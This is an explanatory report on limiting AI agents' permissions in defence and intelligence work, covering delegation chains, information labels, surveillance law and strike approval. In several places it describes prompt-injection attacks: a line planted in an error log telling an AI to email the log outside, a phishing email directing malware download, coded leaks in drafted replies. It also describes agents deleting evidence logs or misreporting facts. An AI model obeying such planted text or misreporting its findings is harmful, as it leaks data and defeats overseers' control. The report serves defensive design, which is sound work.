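An identity of its own tells the server which agent is asking, but not for whom. If the server checks only the agent's permissions, a junior clerk could use a powerful agent to reach files that are closed to the clerk. If it checks only the clerk's, the agent has everything the clerk has. The safer rule is to allow only what passes every relevant limit:

**Permitted actions = user's rights ∩ agent's ceiling ∩ task's scope ∩ current policy**

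The symbol ∩ (intersection) means the items that appear on every list. The user's rights are what the person could do directly. The agent's ceiling is the most the agent may do for anyone. The task's scope is what this job requires, and current policy covers the rules now in force, such as a freeze on changes during an operation. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, describes delegation in much the same way: a task grant passes on part of the user's authority, under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy.

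Suppose that at 17:00 an administrator asks the air base agent to find out why the flight-planning server is slow and email the duty officer a summary. The lists might look like this:

- User's rights: read all server logs, read the maintenance folder, restart programs, shut down servers, send email.
- Agent's ceiling: read all server logs, read the maintenance folder, read network maps, restart programs, send email within the base.
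- Task's scope: read this server's logs, read the maintenance folder, restart programs on this server, email the duty officer.
- Current policy: no restarts or shutdowns while a squadron is planning flights.

The agent may therefore read this server's logs and the maintenance folder, and email the duty officer. It can't shut the server down, because that is above its ceiling. It can't read the network maps, because the administrator has no right to them. On a quiet night it could restart a program, but tonight's policy forbids it.

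The agent now starts a sub-agent to work out the cause, and that sub-agent starts another to search for error messages. Each can pass on only permissions it holds, and for no longer than it holds them:

| Who holds the grant | Who gave it | What it allows | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Administrator | Read this server's logs, read the maintenance folder, email the duty officer | 19:00 |
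| Analysis sub-agent | Main agent | Read this server's logs, read the maintenance folder | 18:00 |
| Search sub-agent | Analysis sub-agent | Read this server's error log | 17:30 |

If Gₙ is the set of permissions at one step of the chain, then Gₙ₊₁ ⊆ Gₙ, meaning that each later set is contained in the one before it. Suppose someone has planted a line in the error log telling any AI that reads it to email the log to an outside address. The search sub-agent has no permission to send email, and it can't get that permission from the analysis sub-agent, which doesn't have it either. If the search sub-agent asked to keep working until 20:00, it would be allowed to work until 18:00 at the latest.

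The chain also lets the administrator's superiors stop all three agents at once. If they remove the administrator's rights at 17:15, the first list is empty and every agent fails its next check. This works only if the server rechecks the lists for each request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a central service that checks identity and permission for every request, and they would allow delegation only with an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. With that record, an investigator can trace an action by the search sub-agent back to the administrator who set the task.

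Cryptography can ensure that permissions only narrow as they are passed on. One method uses a token called a macaroon, which lists some permissions and carries a code that the server computes with a secret key. To narrow the token, the holder adds a restriction, computes a new code from the old code and the restriction, and passes on the token with only the new code. The server can check the token by repeating the calculation. The recipient can add more restrictions but can't remove one, because that would require working out the old code from the new one.

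None of this helps to choose the right scope. Zhou and Zhang note that some systems have a model select the permissions that match a task. If that model misreads the task, the cryptography will protect the wrong scope. When a person writes the scope, the difficulty is that what the agent needs often becomes clear only after it starts. A narrow scope makes the agent stop and request permission, perhaps dozens of times a day, and busy staff may then widen the scope permanently.

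### The confused deputy

A "confused deputy" is a trusted program that someone tricks into using its permissions on their behalf. The programmer Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to the folder that held a company's billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the file.

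The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical version with an AI agent. An organisation has an agent handle procurement approvals and emails to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises one of the procurement agent's minor tools and uses it to send carefully worded requests. The agent changes contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every step.

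Under the intersection rule, the finance system would also check who originated the request. The minor tool has no right to approve payments, so the system would refuse the payment. But this works only if the request still identifies its true origin when it arrives. If the agent repackages the tool's request as its own work for a finance officer, the system uses the officer's rights instead of the tool's and approves the payment.

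A shared account is especially vulnerable because it holds every permission that any of its users needs, when safety requires limiting it to the permissions they all need. The same risk exists when one person builds an agent that colleagues then use, as Agent Designer allows. If the agent kept its builder's permissions, every colleague who ran it could use them.

### Prompt injection

AI agents are easier to confuse than compilers because a model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Prompt injection exploits this by hiding instructions in material that an agent reads. The Five Eyes agencies give the example of a phishing email that tells an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

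The user's rights offer little protection in this case because the agent is reading the mailbox for a legitimate user. It carries out the attacker's instruction with that user's permissions, and the attacker never has to log in. Restricting the agent to the permissions its task requires limits the harm. An agent that only sorts mail has no need to download programs, and if it lacks permission to do so, the phishing email fails even when the model tries to follow the attacker's instruction.

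Zhou and Zhang state the principle that information can influence a decision without granting authority. The agent may take the duty officer's address from a staff directory, but a document it finds along the way can't authorise it to send the report to anyone else. To apply this principle, the software has to track where each piece of text came from and what it may influence, which ordinary permission systems do not do.

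### Stale permissions and the Drift theft

The Five Eyes agencies also warn about stale permissions, which occur when a system checks what an agent may do at startup and then reuses the answer. In their example, a customer support agent keeps relying on saved approvals after an attacker has compromised one of its components, and the attacker then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

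A large data theft in August 2025 showed how much a standing permission can expose. Many companies had connected Salesloft's Drift, an AI chat tool for websites, to their accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales and support records. Drift held a token for each account, a digital pass that let it in without a password. Google's Threat Intelligence Group found that attackers used stolen Drift tokens between about 8 and 18 August to copy large amounts of data from these accounts. They then searched the data for passwords and cloud access keys for other systems. Google estimated that the theft may have affected more than 700 organisations.

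Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, traced the tokens to Drift's cloud environment, which the attackers had reached after months of access to Salesloft's code repository. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, and the FBI published a warning in September. Salesforce's systems accepted the tokens because they were valid, so the attackers did not need to trick the chatbot or find a flaw in Salesforce.

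The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend credentials that expire when a job ends and a fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged action. Either measure would probably have made the Drift tokens much less useful to an attacker. The fresh proof requires a private key as well as a token, so it helps only if the organisation stores the two separately.

Checking every request is especially difficult for armed forces, because a ship or a forward base may lose its connection to the central service for hours. The agent must then either stop working or rely on the last answer it received, which brings back the problem of stale permissions. Short expiry times limit how old that answer can be, but somebody has to decide beforehand how long a disconnected unit's agents may keep working.

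### What researchers have built and tested

Most current research tries to put these limits into software that the model can't override. According to Zhou and Zhang, the protocols that already connect agents to tools and to each other confirm identities and set broad limits on access. Research prototypes aim to control individual operations. In a system called SUDP, the agent never holds a password or token, so an attacker who took it over would find none to steal. The agent describes the operation it wants, the user approves that description, and a separate custodian program that holds the credentials carries out exactly that operation.

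Other prototypes deal with changes during a task. Bounded Agents records an agent's actions and blocks prohibited combinations, such as reading a restricted file and then opening an outside connection. VERA deals with an agent that several people have authorised. If one of them withdraws permission, the agent keeps its access only while someone else's independent grant remains.

Each design depends on conditions that its software can't guarantee. The proof behind Bounded Agents assumes that somebody wrote adequate restrictions and that the system processes requests one at a time. Systems that check an agent's tool calls need accurate information about what each tool does. A tool named "archive" may copy a file to an outside company, and a check on the name alone would miss that.

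Tests of Progent, which checks each tool call against written rules, are good evidence that simple rules stop common attacks, but weak evidence of how well they would protect a military network. Progent cut the share of successful attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark from about 41% to about 2%, according to its developers. AgentDojo simulates office work, banking and travel booking, and its attacks are prompt injections that researchers wrote in advance. A determined intelligence service would study the rules and look for a harmful action that they allow.

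Zhou and Zhang argue that tests should also examine which unauthorised effects remain possible. An agent may finish 1,000 test tasks without emailing an outsider, and so pass a test that counts only bad behaviour, yet still have permission to send such an email. For a defence network, that permission matters more than the test result, because an attacker will try to trigger behaviour that did not occur in testing.

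### A permitted action for a wrong purpose

In another of the Five Eyes agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs. The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs, which investigators might need as evidence.

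The intersection rule would stop this employee, who has no right to delete firewall logs, but not a firewall administrator who made the same request to hide a crime. Administrators delete old logs to free up disk space, so the user's rights, the agent's ceiling and the task's scope might all allow it. The command is identical whether the administrator wants to free up space or hide a crime.

Snowden's copying and Teixeira's reading exploited the same weakness, and an agent can do so without malice. The air base agent has permission to email the duty officer a summary, so every check would still pass if the summary left out the one fault that would have grounded the squadron.

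One attempt to check purpose directly is a system called Task Shield, which examines whether each step contributes to the user's task. This can catch an agent that strays from the task, but Zhou and Zhang point out that a step may help with the task even though nobody authorised it. Because the check only compares steps with the task, it also can't help when the task itself is the problem.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say the system should hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed and approved it.

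## Limits on what an agent may read, combine and pass on

An agent's permissions determine which files it can open, but not what happens to the contents afterwards. An agent with access to two secret files can merge them into one report and send it to someone cleared to read only one of them. Armed forces try to prevent this by labelling information and keeping the labels attached when it is passed on. Laws also restrict what intelligence agencies may search for in data they already hold.

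### The Bell–LaPadula rules

By the early 1970s the US military wanted people with different clearances to share the same computers. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) laid the mathematical foundations for doing this safely, and its model is still one of the most cited in computer security.

In the model, every file and every running program carries a label made of a level, such as secret, and a set of compartments. Cristiá and Rossi (2020), in *Automated Proof of Bell-LaPadula Security Properties*, give the definition for comparing two labels. A label (n₂, c₂) "dominates" a label (n₁, c₁) when:

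**n₁ ≤ n₂ and c₁ ⊆ c₂**

The dominating label has at least as high a level and includes every compartment of the other. If λ(s) is the label of a program s, and λ(o) is the label of a file o, the two rules are:

- No reading up: s may read o only if λ(s) dominates λ(o).
- No writing down: s may write to o only if λ(o) dominates λ(s).

Cristiá and Rossi used a computer to prove that every operation in the model preserves both rules, so a system that starts out secure stays secure, provided the labels are right.

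The Bell–LaPadula rules stop a program from reading data above its clearance and from writing data to a lower level. The first rule copies the clearance system for people, but the second applies only to programs. Sandhu (1993) explains in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* that someone with a secret clearance may write an unclassified letter because the government trusts them to leave the secrets out, whereas a program might contain hidden code. In Sandhu's example, Tom lets Dick read a private file but wants to keep it from Harry. Harry gives Dick a text editor that secretly copies the file to a place where Harry can read it. If the file were secret, the Bell–LaPadula rules would make the copy secret too, and Harry, who has no clearance, couldn't open it.

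An AI agent counts as a program here, even if its colleagues treat it as staff. It can leak without hidden code, because a prompt injection or a simple misjudgement can have the same effect as Harry's editor. The second rule should therefore apply to it. Under that rule, an agent that has read secret material may not write an unclassified summary of it, even a harmless one, unless a person takes responsibility for the release.

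The rules would not have stopped Jack Teixeira, because he was cleared to read the documents and no computer can stop a person from retyping them.

### Combining two compartments

Suppose an analyst asks an agent to compare a secret file of satellite images in compartment A with a secret file of informants' reports in compartment B. The agent's output takes the higher of the two levels and all of the compartments. The symbol ⊔ stands for this combination, called a "join":

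**(secret, {A}) ⊔ (secret, {B}) = (secret, {A, B})**

A colleague with a secret clearance and access only to compartment A may not receive the result, because it also requires access to compartment B. A top secret clearance wouldn't change that.

The colleague can't have a paragraph that seems to be about the images alone, either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes how hard it is to decide which parts of the input to label and track separately, because the model reads its sources as one stream of text. It is safest to assume that every source influenced every sentence. The colleague could instead ask for a new run in which the agent reads only the file in compartment A.

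### Why labels creep upward

Each file an agent reads can add compartments to the agent's output but never remove any. Suppose 200 people at a headquarters have secret clearances, and each compartment admits a random half of them. A report in one compartment has about 100 possible readers. With two compartments it has about 50, with five it has about six, and with eight it may have none. Real compartments overlap more than this, but adding one still can't increase the number of readers.

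Agents make the problem worse because they open many files that turn out to be irrelevant, and each file still adds to the label. An agent with a memory may also carry compartments from one day's work into the next. *SPA* (2026) is one attempt to manage labels for agents that keep working across many requests.

The label also restricts the agent. Once its working text carries A and B, it can't email anyone outside those compartments or save to an ordinary folder. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that strict rules of this kind have cut agents' task completion rate on the AgentDojo benchmark by up to 30%.

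One way to slow the creep is to stop the model from reading material that it only needs to move. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a system at Microsoft called FIDES that does this:

1. A tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation so far.
2. The software stores the data and shows the model only a name for it, such as "email 1".
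3. The model can tell another tool to send "email 1" to someone without having read it.
4. Before sending, the software checks that every recipient may see the contents.
5. If the model needs to know something about the data, it can put a question to a second model, which has no tools and may be limited to answering yes or no.

A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, so a security officer might accept a leak that small. FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With OpenAI's o1 model, it completed 16% more tasks than a basic agent under the same kind of checks.

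Kolluri and colleagues then told the agent about the labels and rules so that it could plan around them, which cut human approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES. Their agent can also ask a person to vouch for an untrusted document once, instead of approving each action that depends on it. They chose not to offer a similar shortcut for lowering a secrecy label, because whether a release is appropriate depends too much on the situation. Lowering a label is probably the step that a headquarters would most like to automate if it wants to share intelligence quickly.

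Labels can also miss information that leaks through an agent's behaviour. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who sees which tools an agent uses, and in what order, may learn something about the data behind its choices. If an agent requests a weather forecast only when a secret file lists an operation for the next day, the request reveals the operation.

### Aggregation

Unclassified facts can reveal a secret when someone combines them, even though the join of their labels is still unclassified. Security officials call this aggregation.

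MeriTalk reports a hypothetical case from Garrett Lee of Broadcom, which sells security software. A military organisation gives an AI system its maintenance schedules, supply chain records, equipment readiness data and deployment plans, each properly protected. A user asks which units are likely to face readiness problems in the next 60 days. The answer is a list of the force's weak points, and none of the sources contained that list.

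Executive Order 13526 already lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals a further connection that itself meets the test for classification. But somebody has to notice the connection. A person might need weeks to gather the records in Lee's example, and may well realise while doing so that the result is sensitive. An agent can gather them in minutes in response to a routine question.

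Officials could write a rule that raises the label whenever an agent reads certain sources together, such as maintenance and deployment data. The rule would cover only the combinations they think of, and they can't review every one, because 20 data sets can be combined in over a million ways. The problem is probably most serious on unclassified platforms such as GenAI.mil, where many people can reach sensitive data and few expect to create a secret by combining it.

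### Training a model on classified data

So far the agent has read classified files without changing the model behind it. Training the model on such files would put their contents into the model. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, based on a March 2026 MIT Technology Review report, describes plans to let AI companies do this in accredited data centres. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. The Pentagon planned to test the approach first on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

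Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September, officials were describing early deployments of "military-tuned" models. These deployments don't show that the March plan went ahead, because a model can be tuned for military work without classified data.

In Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, the policy researcher Aalok Mehta warned that a shared model could reveal classified information to staff who lack the clearance for it. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, who also work at Microsoft, propose a strict rule for this: a person may use a model only if they may read every document in its additional training data. For example, analyst 1 may read reports 1, 2 and 3, analyst 2 may read reports 2, 3 and 4, and analyst 3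 may read only report 3:

| Reports used in training | Who may use the model |
|---|---|
| 3 | All three analysts |
| 2 and 3 | Analysts 1 and 2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Analyst 1 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Nobody |

Training a model on more secret reports reduces the number of people who may use it. A defence ministry that trained one model on all its secret reports and gave it to everyone with a secret clearance would be abandoning the need-to-know principle, because no analyst needs every report.

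Filters on the model's answers are a weak substitute. Bhatt and colleagues point out that a filter can detect patterns such as identity numbers but can't determine whether an answer came from a document the user isn't allowed to read. A model can also reveal a secret without repeating any of its wording.

Developers can instead train a separate add-on for each group of users. *Permit* (2026), a proposal for building permissions into the model's internal processing, notes that this approach is hard to scale when permissions are detailed and hierarchical. A military has thousands of possible combinations of compartments, so it would probably need too many add-ons.

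The simplest alternative is to let the agent fetch documents under the user's own permissions instead of training the model on them. Bhatt and colleagues argue that training is a more effective way to teach a model a specialised field. But if officials restrict a document, they can block the agent's access to it the same day, whereas removing it from a trained model may mean training the model again.

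### Guards between networks

Armed forces sometimes need to move information from a more secret network to a less secret one, for example to send a target's location to an ally. They use a "guard", a tightly controlled computer that connects the two networks and inspects everything that crosses. A guard typically checks a message's label and format, searches for forbidden words and strips out hidden data. A person must also approve the release of some material. When information only needs to enter the more secret network, as with news reports, engineers can use a "data diode", hardware that physically carries signals in only one direction.

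A guard is an exception to the Bell–LaPadula rules. Sandhu describes information flowing from high to a sanitising process and from there to low, but never directly from high to low, so the arrangement depends entirely on trusting the sanitising process.

Guards work best on messages with fixed fields, such as a position, a time and a speed, because software can check each field against a list of allowed values. Agents mostly write prose, which can hide a secret in many ways. Bhatt and colleagues describe an attack in which Bob emails Alice hidden instructions, and her AI assistant drafts a reply that contains restricted data in coded form. The attack can succeed even if a person reviews both the incoming email and the reply. A sensible rule would be to let agents send only fixed-format messages through a guard and have people write the rest, though this would lose much of the time agents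 save.

### Who decides the label

These controls all depend on correct labels, and the Pentagon now plans to have AI help assign them. On 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small pilot to begin within six months, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). The pilot will use the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools that the Air Force developed.

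An Air Force notice in August described an existing classification process with outdated guidance, high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Hundreds of officials can make the initial decision to classify information, and many of them use old software to do it.

If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions. DefenseScoop notes that historically only designated human officials have made such decisions. The phrase could mean that ACME records those officials' decisions, or that it makes the decisions itself.

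Under Executive Order 13526, only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials designated in writing may classify information originally. They must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would cause. Everyone else classifies "derivatively" by copying the markings from their sources into a new document, which must identify who copied them.

An AI agent holds neither original nor derivative classification authority. When it proposes a label for a new kind of information, a designated official still has to accept the proposal and be able to explain the damage that disclosure could cause. When it summarises marked files, the person who issues the summary is the derivative classifier, even if they never opened the sources. That person can easily check that the summary carries all the sources' compartment markings, but checking for aggregation is much harder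 because it requires recognising what the combined information reveals that the separate sources do not.

Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce human errors and speed up sharing with allies, but might also make misclassification faster. Wallin also warned that adversaries could piece together secrets from material the system helps declassify.

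A shared reference adds a risk, because everyone who relies on a wrong entry will repeat the error. An attacker might also plant text in a document to make the AI treat the document as unclassified. The Bell–LaPadula rules would then let every other agent pass the document on.

### Searching intelligence data under Section 702

Intelligence agencies hold large stores of private communications, and the law restricts what their staff may look for in them. The best-known American rules concern Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies make American communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. The agencies therefore also collect messages between those foreigners and Americans.

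The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the programme about once a year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), the court must check that the agencies' procedures for searching the data are consistent with the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. A search must generally be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. Since 2024, FBI staff have also needed prior approval and a written justification to search for an American.

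Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, and Congress had not renewed it by early December. Collection continues because the court approved another year of it in March, until 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a court order for each target. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the House passed a renewal in April but the Senate voted 47–52 against taking it up. In November, supporters were trying to attach a renewal to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill. Their opponents want a separate vote on requiring a warrant to search the collected data for information about Americans.

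The official count of FBI searches for Americans was nearly three million in the year ending November 2021. It fell to 57,094 two years later and 5,518 the year after that. About 1.9 million of the 2021 searches came from large batches meant to find possible victims of foreign hackers. A court opinion published in 2023 described about 278,000 improper searches over several years around that time.

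More recent official figures show much higher FBI compliance. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* cites a government fact sheet listing a rate of 98.9%, and the Justice Department's inspector general found 98.6% for the year to April 2025.

These figures may leave out an important kind of search. In March 2026 the court reportedly objected to tools that let analysts run a broad search and then filter the results down to one American's messages. It found that this filtering was itself a search of that person. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* reports that the agencies had not logged such searches as queries, so the official counts and audits missed them. The government appealed and, as of late October, had not published the ruling, which was legally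 due by 13 September.

### Executive Order 12333 and British warrants

Section 702 covers data that American companies hand over. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs much of the other foreign intelligence collection, such as intercepting signals abroad. Each agency follows procedures that the Attorney General has approved, and no court approves the collection. Under the Department of Defense's 2016 procedures, staff must search only for purposes relevant to their mission and tailor each search to return as little irrelevant information about Americans as practicable. They must also document the reason for any search of unevaluated data that is meant to reveal information about Americans.

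Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, two people must approve most interception before it begins. A minister decides whether a warrant is necessary and proportionate, and a senior judge, called a Judicial Commissioner, must then approve the decision. In an urgent case the minister can act first, but the judge must review the warrant within three working days.

A warrant for bulk interception, in which agencies collect communications in large quantities, lists the purposes for which staff may examine the material. Each selection for examination must also be necessary and proportionate. To select the content of messages because they involve someone known to be in the British Islands, staff normally need a further warrant, again with both approvals. This requirement is close to the warrant rule that American reformers want.

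### Justifying thousands of searches

These laws assume that a person thinks of each search and can write down the reason for it. Suppose an FBI analyst asks an agent to find out who has been helping a foreign hacking group. The agent searches for the group's email addresses, finds 40 new names in the results and searches for those. Some of these people are Americans. Each search depends on the results of the last, so the analyst can't list the searches in advance.

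If the agent ran 2,000 searches for Americans a day and a lawyer spent two minutes on each, the reviews would take 67 hours, more than a full working day for eight lawyers. The agent could probably write well-worded justifications itself, but the rule exists to make a person consider whether the search is warranted, and generated text doesn't show that anybody did.

The analyst could ask for one approval for the whole job. The FBI has tried this with batches of searches, and one of the abuses described in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* shows the danger. An FBI analyst searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign on the grounds that foreigners might be trying to influence it. Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the search terms were linked closely enough to foreign influence to meet the standard.

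A good compliance rate is also less reassuring at this scale. If 1.4% of searches break the rules, 5,518 searches a year produce about 77 violations, while 2,000 searches a day produce over 10,000 violations a year.

The dispute over filters may matter even more for agents. An agent could retrieve a large set of foreigners' messages with one permitted search and load them into its model's input. The analyst could then ask the agent what a particular American had said. If the court's reported reasoning is upheld on appeal, that question should count as a search, but the database would have no record of it. Auditors would need a log of every question put to the agent as well as every command it sent. Groups argued in a November letter to congressional leaders that AI makes analysing Americans' data at scale cheaper and easier than ever. Some suppliers have refused domestic surveillance work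 because of the same concern.

A more workable rule would let the agent search freely for known foreign targets but have the surrounding software block any search or question about an American until a person approves it. The agent could present its evidence for each name, and the analyst would then have to justify 12 names instead of 2,000 searches. But an email address doesn't reveal its owner's nationality, so a person or program must first judge who is an American, and an agent that follows every lead will need that judgement thousands of times.

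## How commanders delegate the authority to act

A server can check whether an agent may send a command, but not whether anyone has the right to order the result. That right matters most when the result is an air strike or an attack on another country's network. In the American armed forces, that right starts with the President and passes through the defence secretary to the commanders responsible for regions such as Europe or the Pacific, and from them to task forces and units. At each step, a commander delegates by passing part of their authority to someone below, but stays answerable for how that person uses it.

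### Rules of engagement

Rules of engagement are orders stating when, where and how military units may use force. The American standing rules, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 2005, begin with self-defence. A unit's commander has the right and the duty to defend it, without asking permission first, when there is a hostile act or clear signs that one is imminent.

Attacking is more restricted. If a senior authority declares an enemy force hostile, units may attack its fighters on sight, even those doing nothing threatening. A lieutenant can't make that declaration. Senior commanders also keep some powers, such as approving strikes across a border, and only the President can order the use of nuclear weapons. A commander may tighten the rules for the units below but not loosen them. Authority therefore narrows as it is passed down, much as permissions do when an agent passes them to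 its sub-agents.

Unlike a list of permissions, rules of engagement contain phrases that somebody has to interpret, such as "hostile intent". A small boat heading fast towards a warship may be making a suicide attack or may only be carrying fishermen. In July 2012 a security team on a US Navy supply ship off Dubai opened fire on such a boat and killed an Indian fisherman. The Navy said the boat had ignored warnings, which the survivors denied. An administrator can give an agent the text of the rules, but no permission setting corresponds to "hostile intent", so either the model or a person has to decide what the phrase means in a particular case.

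### A strike from nomination to approval

Suppose drone footage suggests that a militia is assembling rockets in a warehouse next to a bakery. Under American procedure, the decision to bomb the warehouse would go roughly like this:

1. An intelligence analyst nominates the warehouse as a target and sets out the evidence.
2. Targeting staff check that it is a lawful military target, that destroying it serves the commander's aims, and that it isn't on the no-strike list of hospitals, schools and other protected sites.
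3. Planners choose a weapon, usually the smallest that will destroy the rockets.
4. A trained analyst estimates the harm to civilians.
5. A military lawyer advises whether that harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
6. The officer with authority to approve strikes at this level of expected harm approves the strike, refuses it or sends it up to a superior.
7. Just before the attack, the crew checks that the target is still there and that no more civilians have arrived. If something has changed, they can call it off.

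The harm estimate determines who decides. The American method has five levels of analysis, each more detailed than the last, and analysts stop once they can show that civilian harm is unlikely. Only at the fifth level do they estimate how many people the strike would hurt. In simplified form:

**Expected casualties = area affected × people per square metre × share of them likely to be hurt**

If the bomb would affect 400 square metres of the bakery, and the bakery holds one person per 20 square metres by day, 20 people are at risk. If half of them are likely to be hurt, the estimate is 10. At night, with only four bakers at work, the estimate falls to two. Suppose a colonel may approve strikes with up to five expected casualties and a general up to 20. The daytime strike needs the general's approval, but the colonel can approve the night strike. Real thresholds vary by campaign and are often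 secret.

A high-ranking approver may refuse few requests. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had to approve any planned air strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported in July 2003 that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and received approval for all of them. They may have held back strikes they expected Rumsfeld to reject.

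An AI agent could change who approves a strike without approving anything itself. If it wrongly reports that the bakery is empty, the harm estimate falls to zero and the strike goes to the colonel for approval without the general's knowledge. So an armed force that lets agents prepare harm estimates needs to control who and what can change the figures, as well as who can approve the strike.

### Authority for cyber operations

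Cyber operations have a parallel system of approval, which depends mainly on whose network they touch. Suppose an agent guarding the air base's network detects an intruder connecting from a server abroad. It might be capable of all of these responses:

| Response | Network affected | Who normally authorises it |
|---|---|---|
| Block the server's address and remove the intruder's software | The base's own | The network's defenders, under standing orders |
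| Look for the same intruder on an ally's network | The ally's | A US commander, with the ally's consent |
| Break into the foreign server and disable it | Someone else's, perhaps a private company's | The President, the defence secretary, or a commander to whom they have delegated this power |

Defending the base's own network needs less authority because the military owns it and a mistake mostly hurts the base. The harm can still be serious, for example if the agent blocks the address that supplies pilots with weather data. But the base's commander is the right person to accept that risk.

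Breaking into the foreign server could violate another country's sovereignty or provoke retaliation. It could also expose secret access that an intelligence agency was using to watch the same intruder. The server may belong to an innocent firm in a friendly country. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that American officials had argued in 2016 over whether to warn other governments before US Cyber Command attacked Islamic State propaganda on servers in their countries.

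Until August 2018, a directive from President Obama required the President's specific approval for cyber operations likely to have significant consequences, after a review in which other departments could object. President Trump replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13. The memorandum is classified, but officials have said that it lets the President delegate defined powers to the defence secretary, who can then approve time-sensitive operations without seeking White House approval for each one. In 2021 the head of Cyber Command, General Paul Nakasone, told senators that the command had carried out more than two dozen operations against foreign threats to the 2020 election.

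The 2018 change moved decisions from the President to a cabinet member and senior officers, who can still weigh diplomatic risks. It did not give a network's defenders a general right to counterattack. An agent pursuing an intruder has no clear stopping point, because the address of a hijacked hospital server abroad looks much like that of a server on the base. The safest arrangement is for the software around the agent to hold a list of the systems the unit is responsible for and block active measures against any others.

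### Aegis and conditions set in advance

Navies have delegated lethal decisions to software for decades, within tight bounds. Aegis, the system that defends many American warships against aircraft and missiles, links a ship's radar, computers and missile launchers. Since an anti-ship missile may leave the crew less than a minute to respond, the captain can decide beforehand what Aegis may shoot at by itself. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) describes settings that range from manual control to a mode in which Aegis fires at anything that meets the captain's conditions unless the crew stops it.

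The real conditions are secret, but a captain might let Aegis fire only at an object that meets all of these:

- It is within 30 kilometres of the ship.
- It is flying below 100 metres and faster than 900 kilometres an hour.
- It is heading for the ship.
- It does not return the radio signal that identifies friendly aircraft.

The captain uses judgement in setting the conditions and deciding whether to switch on the automatic mode. The captain may leave it off near a busy coast. Aegis can't reinterpret the conditions or add a new type of target on its own.

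Even precise conditions can match the wrong object. In the 1991 Gulf War, the frigate USS Jarrett had a Phalanx, a smaller automatic gun for defence against missiles, set to engage targets by itself. It fired at decoy material that the battleship USS Missouri had released, and several rounds hit the Missouri. Crews that make the decision themselves can also hit the wrong target. In 1988, the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had displayed the airliner's altitude correctly, but crew members reported that the airliner was descending when it was climbing.

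Commanders can set limits of this kind for an AI agent if the limits are based on things that sensors or software can measure, such as a place, a time or an address. Most of the work that makes agents attractive can't be defined by such measurements. For example, a commander who asks an agent to "find the militia's supply network" has set an aim but left the agent to work out what counts as part of the network.

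### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 original, describes the current text as its first major update. The directive sorts weapons by what the operator does, whatever the technology inside:

| Type of weapon | Definition | Common name |
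|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected | Human in the loop |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and engages targets by itself, but an operator can step in and stop it | Human on the loop |
| Autonomous, without supervision | Selects and engages targets by itself once someone has activated it | Human out of the loop |

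A "specific group" means something like one particular formation of tanks. An operator who tells a drone to attack any tank of a certain model hasn't selected a specific group, so the drone counts as autonomous. A guided missile that homes in on the aircraft its operator chose is semi-autonomous, however advanced its guidance.

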